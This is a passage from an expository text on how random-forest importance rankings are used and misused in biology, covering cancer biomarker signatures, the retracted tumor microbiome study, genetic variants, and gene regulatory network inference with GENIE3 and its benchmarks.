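Some researchers reply that the lists contain different genes but reflect the same biology. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* argues that signatures with few genes in common still point to the same *pathways*, which are groups of genes that work together on a process. If so, a biologist could interpret the pathways instead of the individual genes.

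Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same...?*, compared van 't Veer's 70 genes with a separate list of 76. They looked for processes represented on both lists more often than chance would explain, and found only cell proliferation and its variants.

They also found that earlier evidence of agreement relied on a calculation that overstated its statistical significance. One pathway had eight genes among the 11,342 in the data, and one of those eight was on the 70-gene list. The usual p-value is the probability that a random list would contain *at least* one of the eight, which is 0.035. The earlier analysis instead used the probability of *more than* one, which is 0.0005. Since the researchers had tested 552 pathways, a p-value of 0.035 is unremarkable.

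The reply is therefore partly right. The lists do share a process, proliferation, which helps explain why they give similar forecasts, but doctors knew about it long before anyone measured thousands of genes at once. Venet and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown that proliferation drives breast cancer, since it could just accompany the actual driver.

### Tree depth and sample quality

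A biomarker list can also depend on software settings. In *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (October 2026), Chowdhury and Kamal tested how tree depth affects Boruta, a method that confirms predictors that repeatedly score higher than shuffled copies of the predictors. The documentation for BorutaPy, the most widely used Python version, recommends trees 3 to 7 levels deep and uses a depth of 5 in its example. Chowdhury and Kamal found no published evidence for this advice.

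They used RNA measurements from 10,469 tumors of 33 types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. In each training set, they reduced the genes to 3,000 candidates and ran Boruta with several random seeds at each depth. They measured the overlap between two lists of 500 genes as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Accuracy in the table is the share of tumors a logistic regression classified correctly, averaged over the cancer types.

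| | Depth 5 | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Genes confirmed | 472 | 1,659 |
| Overlap between seeds, top 500 genes | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy with the top 50 genes | 0.809 | 0.889 |
| Best markers of the eight largest cancer types found in the top 500 | 16% | 62% |

The lists from the two depths shared only about 270 of their 500 genes (an overlap of 0.37). With different seeds at the same depth, the lists shared about 457 genes at depth 5 and 482 at unlimited depth. A scientist who varied only the seed would have found the shallow list stable and missed its dependence on depth.

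A tree with five levels has at most 31 splits and 32 leaves, so it can't give each of the 33 cancer types its own leaf. Unrestricted trees had a median depth of 33. The shallow tree uses its few splits on genes that separate broad groups of cancers. Genes that distinguish similar cancers are rarely chosen for a split, so they rarely beat the shuffled copies. Logistic regression was less accurate with the shallow list than with 50 genes drawn at random from the 3,000 candidates, which gave an accuracy of 0.849. Boosted trees did slightly better with the shallow list.

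The effect also appeared with permutation importance. It was small when Chowdhury and Kamal classified 981 breast tumors into five subtypes, because the trees for that task were naturally much shallower. They recommend leaving depth unlimited, or first growing one unrestricted forest and then setting any limit above about 75% of the median depth of its trees.

They also checked whether the candidate genes reflected sample quality. RNA breaks down in poorly preserved tissue, so the number of genes detected in a sample is a rough measure of its quality. Among tumors of the same type, 32% of the candidates had a correlation with this number stronger than 0.3, positive or negative. The share was 8% for protein-coding genes but 57% for a mixed group of mostly *pseudogenes*, which are defective copies of other genes. The selection method contributed to this because it reserved places for each type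 of gene, even when few genes of that type were informative.

Removing genes that track sample quality before selection barely changed accuracy on the tumors set aside for the final test (0.943 with the filter and 0.942 without it, using 1,000 genes), so accuracy can't show whether a list contains such genes. Boruta with unlimited depth rejected most of them anyway, leaving 5% in its top 500 compared with 15% at depth 5. Some may still reflect real biology, because the number of detected genes also depends on how much of a sample is tumor and how active its cells are. All the data came from one collection, so the researchers plan to repeat the tests on tumors from elsewhere.

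### A shrimp virus at the top of the ranking

Another study of The Cancer Genome Atlas shows that an artifact can make models highly accurate. In 2020, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* reported that most major cancers have a distinctive set of microbes. Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego searched 18,116 samples for genetic material from bacteria and viruses, then used machine learning models to identify cancer types from the microbes in tumors and even in blood. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. The work helped launch a company, Micronoma.

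The models were boosted trees, not random forests, but they also ranked the microbes by importance. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the highly ranked microbes live in places like the deep sea and had never been found in people. For one adrenal cancer, the top-ranked microbe was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. The team reanalyzed the data and found two major errors.

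The first was that the original analysis had misclassified human DNA as bacterial DNA. Many published bacterial genomes accidentally contain stretches of human DNA, and the group's reference database didn't include the human genome, so leftover human fragments matched these bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, the original study counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* DNA per sample, while the reanalysis found 36.

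The other error came from *normalization*, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories. Every adrenal tumor had a raw count of zero for the shrimp virus. After normalization, 71 of the 79 had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples in the data set had a value that low. Normalization had in effect labeled the adrenal tumors. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly how this happened.

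To see how much these labels could explain, they selected 12,803 tumors and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values and ran the original group's code. The models still detected a median of 94% of the tumors of a given type and correctly excluded 90% of the others.

A random forest would have made the same mistake. Its trees also split the data at cut points, and a single cut just above 3.078874655 would separate most of the adrenal tumors from nearly everything else. Measuring permutation importance on held-out samples would not have helped, because those samples had gone through the same normalization. The ranking was still useful in one respect, because its implausible entries led the critics to check the data. Gihawi and colleagues point out that implausibility alone did not invalidate the findings. Some microbes do cause cancer,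 such as the papillomaviruses behind cervical cancer.

The original group defended their work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), writing that the normalization was not given the cancer types. In samples from a single sequencing center, they found that models trained on raw and on normalized data were equally accurate and ranked the microbes similarly. That comparison doesn't rule out misclassified human DNA, which would affect the raw counts too. But the group also repeated the analysis with cleaner databases and with the critics' own methods, and reported that they still found differences between cancers.

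*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers had considered the criticism and the response and confirmed that the data no longer supported the affected conclusions. By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had used its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of the papers that had used the data, reporting in *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce their results with updated methods. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later covered 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

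Tumor and blood samples are especially prone to such errors because they contain little microbial DNA. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* warns that contaminated laboratory supplies, misclassified human DNA and differences between sequencing centers can dominate the results from these samples, but matter less in stool, which is full of microbes.

### Genetic variants that travel together

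Inherited variants, most commonly single-letter differences in DNA, have an advantage as predictors because a disease can't cause them. But they are hard to interpret because they are often correlated. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to occur in the same people, which geneticists call *linkage disequilibrium*. Kang, Rancati and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, put the number of common single-letter variants at about 10 million. Many studies measure only a fraction of the variants, so the top-ranked one may just lie near an unmeasured variant that affects the disease.

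A variant that doesn't affect a trait can still work as a marker if it is correlated with a neighboring causal variant, but the weaker the correlation, the worse the marker. Suppose the causal variant explains 2% of the variation in a trait, and its neighbor has a squared correlation of 0.8 with it. If the neighbor has no other link to the trait, it explains 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% of the variation. These correlations differ between populations. In a population where the squared correlation is only 0.2, the same marker would explain 0.4%, even if the causal variant had the same effect.

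Ancestry can also create associations unrelated to a variant's effect. If one ancestry group is more common among patients than among healthy controls, every variant more common in that group will help a forest classify patients correctly.

When a study measures many neighboring variants, dilution can lower the whole region's rank unless the researchers score its variants as a group. Finding the causal variant within the region may then require data from populations in which the variants are correlated differently, or experiments that edit the DNA of cells.

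Kang and colleagues describe more than 100 publications between 1997 and 2015 that looked for genetic variants linked to the side effects of radiotherapy. The results were largely inconclusive, and other researchers rarely confirmed them in independent patients.

### From a ranked list to a usable marker

A ranked variable has to pass several tests before doctors can rely on it. Researchers should first fix the rule's variables, weights and cutoff before applying it unchanged to an *independent cohort*, meaning new patients, preferably from other hospitals. This test exposes chance findings and patterns peculiar to one hospital. If researchers adjust the cutoff to suit the new patients, they need another cohort to test the adjusted cutoff.

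Researchers should also measure the marker with a different laboratory method. A gene that ranked high in RNA sequencing data should still predict the outcome when measured by, for example, PCR, which copies and counts chosen sequences. An independent cohort can't replace this step if its data go through the same flawed processing. A direct test for the shrimp virus in adrenal tumors would presumably not have detected it.

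Finally, a new marker should improve on what doctors already know, such as a patient's age and the size and grade of the tumor. Refit importance can measure this if the comparison model contains all the established markers. For breast cancer, these should include a measure of proliferation. Drier and Domany note that several publications questioned whether gene signatures did better than a single gene or standard clinical measures.

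MammaPrint has gone through all of these steps, although its genes were ranked by correlation, not by a forest. A follow-up study in 2002 tested the 70 genes on tumors from 295 patients, but 61 of them had also been in the original study. The commercial version then replaced the general research chip with a smaller one designed for the test.

The MINDACT trial, whose main results appeared in 2016, compared the 70-gene test with standard clinical criteria in almost 6,700 women. Women whose risk was high by the clinical criteria but low by the test were randomly assigned to have one or the other guide the decision about chemotherapy. After five years, about 95% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive and free of distant metastases, 1.5 percentage points fewer than among those who received it. In women aged 50 or younger, the difference was about 5 points after eight years. Doctors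 can use these figures to advise a patient about chemotherapy without knowing whether any of the 70 genes makes a tumor spread.

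## Can importances reconstruct a gene regulatory network?

A biomarker ranking has a single response, the disease. Biologists can also fit a separate forest for each gene, with that gene as the response, to try to work out which genes control which others. These relationships form a *gene regulatory network*, a graph with arrows from regulator genes to the genes whose activity they control. A correct network would come close to describing a mechanism, because it would show how a change in one gene reaches the rest of the cell.

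To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and usually makes a protein from that copy. The amount of RNA is the gene's *expression*. Proteins called *transcription factors* control the expression of other genes. *Integration of single-cell multi-omics for gene regulatory network inference* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reduces this control to two events. An active transcription factor binds to DNA near a gene, and the binding raises or lowers the gene's RNA level.

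Laboratories can easily measure the RNA levels of thousands of genes at once. These measurements don't show where a transcription factor binds or whether it is active, so a method that uses only expression data has to infer regulation from how RNA levels vary together.

### How GENIE3 works

Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods*, introduced GENIE3, which builds a network from importance scores:

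1. Scale the expression of every gene to a variance of 1.
2. Choose one gene as the target, and grow a forest that predicts its expression from the expression of all the other genes. If the biologist has a list of known transcription factors, use only those as predictors.
3. Calculate the impurity importance of each predictor. The importance of gene $i$ in the forest for gene $j$ is the score of the arrow $i \to j$.
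4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every gene, so that 100 genes require 100 forests.
5. Pool the scores from all the forests into one ranking of candidate arrows.

The user then chooses a cutoff and draws only the arrows that score above it. Huynh-Thu and colleagues tried and failed to derive a cutoff from the forests' prediction errors, and they left open how to choose one.

Without the scaling in step 1, arrows into the most variable genes would rank highest, because the importances in a fully grown tree add up to nearly the whole variance of the target. After scaling, the scores of the arrows into each gene add up to about 1, even if the gene's forest predicts new samples badly. Huynh-Thu and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving less weight to forests that predicted poorly, but the resulting networks were worse.

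### False arrows among three genes

Three genes are enough to show how GENIE3 can go wrong. Suppose $R$ has variance 1, and consider two possible networks. In the first, $R$ regulates both $A$ and $B$:

$$A = R + \text{noise}, \qquad B = R + \text{noise}.$$

In the second, $R$ regulates $A$, and $A$ regulates $B$:

$$A = R + \text{noise}, \qquad B = A + \text{noise}.$$

All the noise has variance 1. We can approximate the scores by averaging what each predictor adds over every ordering of the predictors, as in Louppe and colleagues' formula. Here we measure what a predictor adds by the share of variance it explains. In the first network, $R$ alone explains 50% of the variance of $B$, $A$ alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 50%. $A$ therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after $R$, so the arrow $A \to B$ gets the average, 0.125.

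| Candidate arrow | Score with a shared regulator | Score with an indirect path |
|---|---|---|
| $R \to A$ | 0.38 (real) | 0.29 (real) |
| $R \to B$ | 0.38 (real) | 0.17 |
| $A \to B$ | 0.13 | 0.50 (real) |
| $B \to A$ | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| $A \to R$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $B \to R$ | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When $R$ regulates both $A$ and $B$, the importances give arrows in both directions between $A$ and $B$, although neither affects the other. The backward arrows into $R$ score almost as high as the real ones. When the path is $R \to A \to B$, the backward arrow $B \to A$ scores higher than the real arrow $R \to A$, so a user who kept the top two arrows would draw a loop between $A$ and $B$ and leave out $R$. The arrow $R \to B$ is a milder error because $R$ does influence $B$, but only through $A$, and the network is supposed to show direct regulation.

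A list of known transcription factors helps a great deal. If it contains only $R$, the first network can have only the two real arrows. But if $R$ is missing from the data, $A$ and $B$ still predict each other with a score of 0.25 each, giving two false arrows that more samples would not remove.

### The DREAM contests

Researchers have compared methods for reconstructing gene networks in a series of contests called DREAM, the Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods. Contestants submit a ranking of arrows, and the organizers compare it with a reference network that the contestants have not seen.

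At any cutoff, *precision* is the share of predicted arrows that are real, and *recall* is the share of real arrows the method finds. Lowering the cutoff raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve summarizes performance across all cutoffs in one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking has an area close to the share of possible arrows that are real (Huynh-Thu and Geurts, 2018, *dynGENIE3*).

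GENIE3 won the part of the fourth contest, DREAM4, that simulated small random changes in the activity of all the genes at once. The 12 entries were tested on five networks of 100 genes, each with 100 simulated samples. GENIE3's area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.15 to 0.23, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 for the runner-up. Guessing would score about 0.02, because each network has roughly 200 real arrows among 9,900 possible ones. GENIE3 therefore scored about six to twelve times what guessing would, but an area of 0.2 means that precision averages only about 20% across the levels of recall.

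GENIE3's performance depended on how many regulators a gene had. In the network it predicted best, it ranked the right regulator first for about two-thirds of the genes with a single regulator. For genes with two, it usually found one but rarely both, and for genes with three or more it had trouble finding any.

The fifth contest, DREAM5, added real data from the bacterium *E. coli* and from yeast. GENIE3 again performed best. The areas below come from *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks through robust precision matrix estimation*, and the numbers of genes and samples come from *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*. The guessing column gives the share of candidate arrows that are real in the contest's reference networks.

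| Data | Genes | Samples | GENIE3 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,643 | 805 | 0.288 | 0.015 |
| *E. coli* | 4,511 | 805 | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| Yeast | 5,950 | 536 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

GENIE3 was about 20 times better than guessing on simulated data and seven times better in *E. coli*, but barely better in yeast. All seven methods in the comparison scored between 0.019 and 0.028 in yeast, so the problem is not specific to forests. One likely reason is that yeast controls many transcription factors after making their RNA, which makes the RNA level a poor measure of how active the protein is. The reference networks are also incomplete, so some arrows counted as errors may be real.

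Different methods make different mistakes, and *Wisdom of crowds in network inference* (2012) reports that combining their rankings gave the best overall performance. The researchers used a combined ranking to choose 53 regulatory links in *E. coli* that nobody had observed before. Laboratory tests supported 23 of them (43%) and failed to support the other 30. A biologist who picked links to test at random would do far worse.

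Even in *E. coli*, GENIE3's results depend heavily on knowing the transcription factors in advance. Huynh-Thu and colleagues tested it on 907 expression profiles, checking its predictions against 3,433 confirmed interactions among 1,471 genes. With a list of transcription factors, it was competitive with other methods. When any gene could be a regulator, precision did not exceed 6% at any cutoff, which they describe as only slightly better than guessing. A randomly chosen link from one gene to another would be right 0.16% of the time, so a precision near 6% would be well above chance, but a biologist who followed up 100 predicted links would still find at most about six confirmed ones.

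### Do the arrows point the right way?

Correlation is the same in both directions, so a network built from correlations has lines instead of arrows. GENIE3 gives the two directions different scores because they come from different forests. In DREAM4, this accounted for most of its lead over CLR, a method that scores pairs of genes by mutual information. When Huynh-Thu and colleagues ignored direction, GENIE3 had an overall score of 36.7 and CLR had 35.8. When they counted direction, GENIE3 scored 40.5 and CLR 31.6.

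For real arrows with no real arrow in the opposite direction, GENIE3 wrongly predicted the reverse 20% of the time among the top-ranked arrows and 26–28% of the time further down the ranking. Guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. The predicted directions therefore contain some information, but roughly one in four is wrong even in simulated data.

The number of targets per regulator may explain why the directions are better than chance. Suppose a transcription factor regulates ten genes. In the forest that predicts the transcription factor's expression, the ten targets split the importance, so each arrow from a target to the transcription factor gets a low score. In the forest that predicts one target's expression, the transcription factor is the best predictor and gets a large share of the importance, so the arrow from the transcription factor to the target gets a higher score.

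The opposite happens when one gene has many regulators. Let $T = A_1 + A_2 + A_3$, where the three regulators are independent and have equal variance. In the forest for $T$, each regulator gets a third of the credit, 0.33. In the forest for $A_1$, the predictors are $T$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. $T$ explains a third of the variance of $A_1$ if it comes first, half if it comes second and all of it if it comes last, so its score is

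$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1\right) = 0.61.$$

The backward arrow $T \to A_1$ scores almost twice as high as the real arrow $A_1 \to T$. The direction GENIE3 infers therefore depends on how many partners each gene has as well as on which gene acts on the other.

Most biologists avoid the problem of inferring direction by giving GENIE3 a list of transcription factors. Every arrow then starts at a transcription factor, but that direction comes from the list, not the forest. The direction between two transcription factors is still uncertain, and these are the directions that matter most for working out which gene is at the top of a regulatory hierarchy.

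### Tests on single cells

The early contests used *bulk* samples, where each measurement is an average over many cells. Newer instruments measure RNA in individual cells, so one experiment can provide thousands of cases. However, each cell contains little RNA, so the instrument often records a zero for an active gene.

In *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance*, Chen and Mar (2018) tested eight methods on single-cell data, using two real data sets and two simulated ones. The methods included GENIE3 and three designed for single cells. Most performed poorly on both real and simulated data. One of the single-cell methods did well on the simulated data but not on the real data. The methods also produced very different networks from the same data, so a biologist's conclusions would have depended on the choice of method.

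BEELINE, a test framework from 2020, made such comparisons more systematic. According to *Machine learning methods for gene regulatory network inference*, it uses synthetic networks, published models of real regulatory circuits and experimental data. One of its measures is *early precision*. If the reference network has 1,000 arrows, this is the share of a method's top 1,000 arrows that are also in the reference. Dividing it by the precision expected from a random ranking gives a ratio, which is 1 when a method does no better than chance. The methods' accuracy was moderate overall and better on the synthetic networks than on the models of real circuits. On experimental data, the ratios were close to 1 when the reference consisted of binding sites measured in the same type of cell.

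Tree-based methods were nevertheless among the best. *Topological benchmarking of algorithms to infer gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA-seq data* lists GRNBoost2 among BEELINE's four top performers. Like GENIE3, GRNBoost2 fits one model per gene, but it uses boosted trees instead of a random forest, which makes it fast enough for large single-cell data sets. Its scores mean the same thing as GENIE3's, so its networks can contain the same false arrows.

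More elaborate methods have not clearly solved the problem. In a 2025 comparison on the geneRNIB benchmark, simple methods based on gene expression often did better than complex ones that also used other kinds of data.

### Can expression data alone control false discoveries?

A biologist might accept a network with few arrows if most of them were right. *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024), by Eric Kernfeld and colleagues, examined whether a method could at least accurately estimate how many of its arrows are false.

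Kernfeld and colleagues used knockoffs (artificial copies of the predictors) to select regulators at a chosen false discovery rate. Knockoffs can exclude regulators that act only through another measured gene, and they work whatever the shape of the relationship between a regulator and its target. Because the reference networks were incomplete, Kernfeld and colleagues adjusted their estimates to avoid counting untested regulatory links as false.

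Kernfeld and colleagues then compared the selected arrows with independent evidence, including *chromatin immunoprecipitation* (ChIP), which finds the stretches of DNA that a protein binds. The observed share of false arrows was higher than the method reported. They concluded that unmeasured confounding is a major cause of false discoveries in these networks.

The three-gene example shows why a conditional test can't prevent this. If $R$ is missing from the data, $A$ adds information about $B$ beyond everything else that was measured. Selecting $A$ in a knockoff test is therefore not a statistical error, but the arrow $A \to B$ is still false. The missing variable need not be a gene. In *Problems in causal modeling of transcriptional regulation*, Kernfeld points out that RNA measurements leave major aspects of a cell's state unobserved. A cell's growth rate, for example, can raise the expression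 of hundreds of genes at once.

Another study suggests that such shared influences are common. In *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data*, Larsen, Röttger and colleagues compared known regulatory links with a large collection of expression data. The expression of transcription factors correlated only modestly with that of their targets. The correlation tended to be positive even for transcription factors that repress their targets, where you would expect it to be negative. Something that raises or lowers the expression of both genes together could produce this pattern.

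Kernfeld and colleagues reached their conclusion by elimination, so it depends on how well they accounted for other sources of error. ChIP is an imperfect standard, because a protein can bind near a gene without affecting it. Still, their results mean that a 10% false discovery rate calculated from expression data alone does not guarantee that 90% of the arrows in the network are real.

### Adding time and binding sites

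If a regulator changes before its target does, the order is evidence about direction. Huynh-Thu and Geurts therefore developed dynGENIE3 for data in which biologists measure expression repeatedly after disturbing the cells. Instead of predicting a gene's level from the other genes at the same moment, the forest predicts how fast the cell is making the gene's RNA:

$$\frac{\Delta x_j}{\Delta t} + \alpha_j x_j = f_j(x).$$

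Here $x_j$ is the expression of gene $j$ at one measurement, $\Delta x_j$ is its change by the next measurement, $\Delta t$ is the time between the two, and $\alpha_j$ is the rate at which the gene's RNA decays. The left side is the observed rate of change plus the rate of loss to decay. The forest learns the function $f_j$, which predicts the left side from $x$, the expression of all genes at the first measurement. The importance scores then give the arrows, as in GENIE3.

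dynGENIE3 did much better than GENIE3 on simulated 100-gene networks from the DREAM4 contest. A contest score of 10 means that a random ranking would do as well with a probability of about $10^{-10}$. With time series alone, GENIE3 scored 13.6, dynGENIE3 47.6 and guessing 0.6. A slower method called CSI scored 57.5, but it could take more than 48 hours for each target gene, while dynGENIE3 took minutes for a whole network.

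The gain was inconsistent in real organisms. Huynh-Thu and Geurts counted how many of the top 500 arrows were in a reference network and compared that count with the counts for 10,000 random networks. dynGENIE3 did significantly better than chance in yeast, fruit flies and *E. coli*, but GENIE3 found more real arrows than dynGENIE3 in fruit flies and *E. coli*. The results also depended strongly on the decay rates. In *E. coli*, dynGENIE3 found many real arrows with decay rates measured in the laboratory, but none in its top 500 with rates estimated from the expression data.

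They hoped to choose the decay rates by out-of-bag prediction accuracy. In yeast, the more accurate forests recovered more of the real arrows, but in fruit flies and *E. coli* they recovered fewer. Forests that predict gene expression more accurately can therefore give a worse network, much as accurate yield predictions didn't guarantee a meaningful ranking of chemical descriptors.

Desai, Sartor and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Gene Regulatory Network Inference by Incorporating Rates of Transcriptional Changes*, kept GENIE3 but gave more weight to moments just before a gene's expression changed sharply. This improved the match between predicted targets and those found by ChIP for all five body-clock transcription factors they tested, but not for STAT5A and STAT5B. Cells activate these two proteins after making them, and even perfectly timed RNA measurements can miss a change in a regulator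 that doesn't involve its RNA.

Binding sites provide another kind of evidence. Each transcription factor tends to recognize a short DNA sequence, its *motif*. SCENIC, a 2017 method for single-cell data, first uses GENIE3 or GRNBoost to find the genes whose expression each transcription factor predicts. It then checks whether the factor's motif is unusually common near those genes, and drops the genes without it. Finally, it measures how active the remaining genes are, as a group, in each cell.

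In the three-gene example, the motif check would remove $A \to B$ if the DNA near $B$ lacked the motif for $A$. But short motifs occur by chance at many places in the genome, and related transcription factors often share one. A motif shows only that a protein could bind there. According to *From binding to networks* (Sumner, Bargmann and Haak, 2026), even actual binding is not enough to infer regulation, because it may not change the gene's expression.

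### Switching genes off

The most direct way to find out whether $A$ regulates $B$ is to change $A$ and see what happens to $B$. The DREAM4 data included simulated *knockouts*, in which the experimenter disables one gene at a time. A simple method for using them calculates

$$\frac{|\text{level of } B \text{ without } A \;-\; \text{normal level of } B|}{\text{standard deviation of } B}$$

and uses the result as the score of the arrow $A \to B$. The table compares this with the forest methods on the 100-gene networks.

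| Method | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 0.6 |
| GENIE3 | steady-state samples, including knockouts | 31.7 |
| dynGENIE3 | steady-state samples and time series | 73.5 |
| Knockout comparison | knockouts | 99.0 |
| Knockout comparison × dynGENIE3 | all | 132.8 |

GENIE3 also had the knockout samples, but didn't use the information about which gene was disabled in each. A formula that used this information did far better without any machine learning. Multiplying the formula's scores by those of dynGENIE3 raised the total further, so the forests did add something.

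The same was true in real bacteria. *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential for accurate gene regulatory network inference* used only the *E. coli* samples from DREAM5 in which experimenters had disabled or overactivated a known gene. Methods that used the identity of that gene had areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.30 to 0.38. The other methods scored 0.01 to 0.03, with GENIE3 at 0.03. Guessing scores about 0.01 on the full *E. coli* network.

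*DREAM3* points out that researchers usually can't knock out every gene, and that knocking out a gene that is inactive under normal conditions reveals nothing about what it regulates. A knockout also changes indirect targets. If $R$ regulates $A$ and $A$ regulates $B$, knocking out $R$ changes both.

Experimenters can now reduce the activity of thousands of human genes, one per cell, and measure RNA in each cell. CausalBench, which Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses more than 200,000 such measurements to test network methods. Nobody knows the true network in these cells, so one of its tests checks whether the expression of $B$ shifts in cells where the experimenters reduced $A$. Existing methods that used the perturbations did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, although entries to a later contest on the same data improved on them. A method evidently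 has to use perturbation data well to benefit from them, which is harder with noisy single-cell measurements than with clean simulated knockouts.

Recent methods try to combine perturbations with corrections for hidden influences. *Confounder-robust causal discovery and inference in Perturb-seq* (2026) reports that its method infers networks more accurately than methods without such a correction, in simulations and in human leukemia cells. The simulations are stronger evidence because their true networks are known. *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* applies knockoffs to thousands of perturbations to separate direct from indirect effects. It checks the results against STRING, a database of protein interactions, but this check is only partial because two proteins can interact without either regulating the other's gene.

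### A prediction checked in mutant wheat

Most biologists who use GENIE3 want to know whether a particular transcription factor's predicted targets are worth studying. *The Wheat GENIE3 Network Provides Biologically-Relevant Information in Polyploid Wheat* (Harrington, Backhaus and colleagues, 2020) tested this for *NAM-A1*, a gene that controls how wheat leaves age and pass nutrients to the rest of the plant. Other researchers had built the network from 850 RNA samples and 3,384 transcription factors, and kept the top one million predicted links from transcription factors to targets, or about 300 per transcription factor.

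Harrington and colleagues compared the predicted targets with genes whose expression differed between normal plants and mutants with a defective copy of *NAM-A1*. The expression data came from samples that were not used to build the network.

| Days after flowering | Genes changed in the mutant | Predicted targets among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 866 | 12 of 79 (15%) |
| 22 | 130 | 4 of 79 (5%) |

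For a typical transcription factor in the network, none of the predicted targets were among the changed genes. Wheat has tens of thousands of genes, so a random list of 79 would probably contain only one or two of the 866 changed genes. The network therefore gave a biologist a much better starting point than a random list.

However, at 12 days, 67 of the 79 predicted targets of *NAM-A1* had not detectably changed in the mutant, and the network had missed 854 genes that had. Harrington and colleagues suggest that *NAM-A1* may regulate some of the 67 in other tissues or at other times, since the network covers the whole plant, while the mutant samples came from a single leaf at two stages. This is plausible, but it makes the predictions hard to refute.

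The mutation was in *NAM-A1*, but 20 other transcription factors had a larger share of their predicted targets among the changed genes. Harrington and colleagues treat these 20 as candidate regulators of aging, and 14 of them were more active in aging leaves. The result also shows that such an overlap can't identify which transcription factor is responsible. Genes involved in aging change expression at similar times, so a forest can predict their expression from any transcription factor with the same timing.

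The direction of some arrows is equally doubtful. Bread wheat inherited three similar genomes from its ancestors, and *NAM-A1* and *NAM-D1* are counterparts in two of them. In the network, each is a predicted target of the other, and they share 62% of their possible targets. They could regulate each other, but two nearly identical genes regulated in the same way would produce the same pair of arrows.

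The 12 confirmed predictions show an effect of *NAM-A1*, because the plants differed in that gene. *NAM-A1* may still affect some of the 12 only through another transcription factor. To find out which ones it controls directly, biologists would need to test whether the NAM-A1 protein binds to the DNA near each gene, for example with ChIP.
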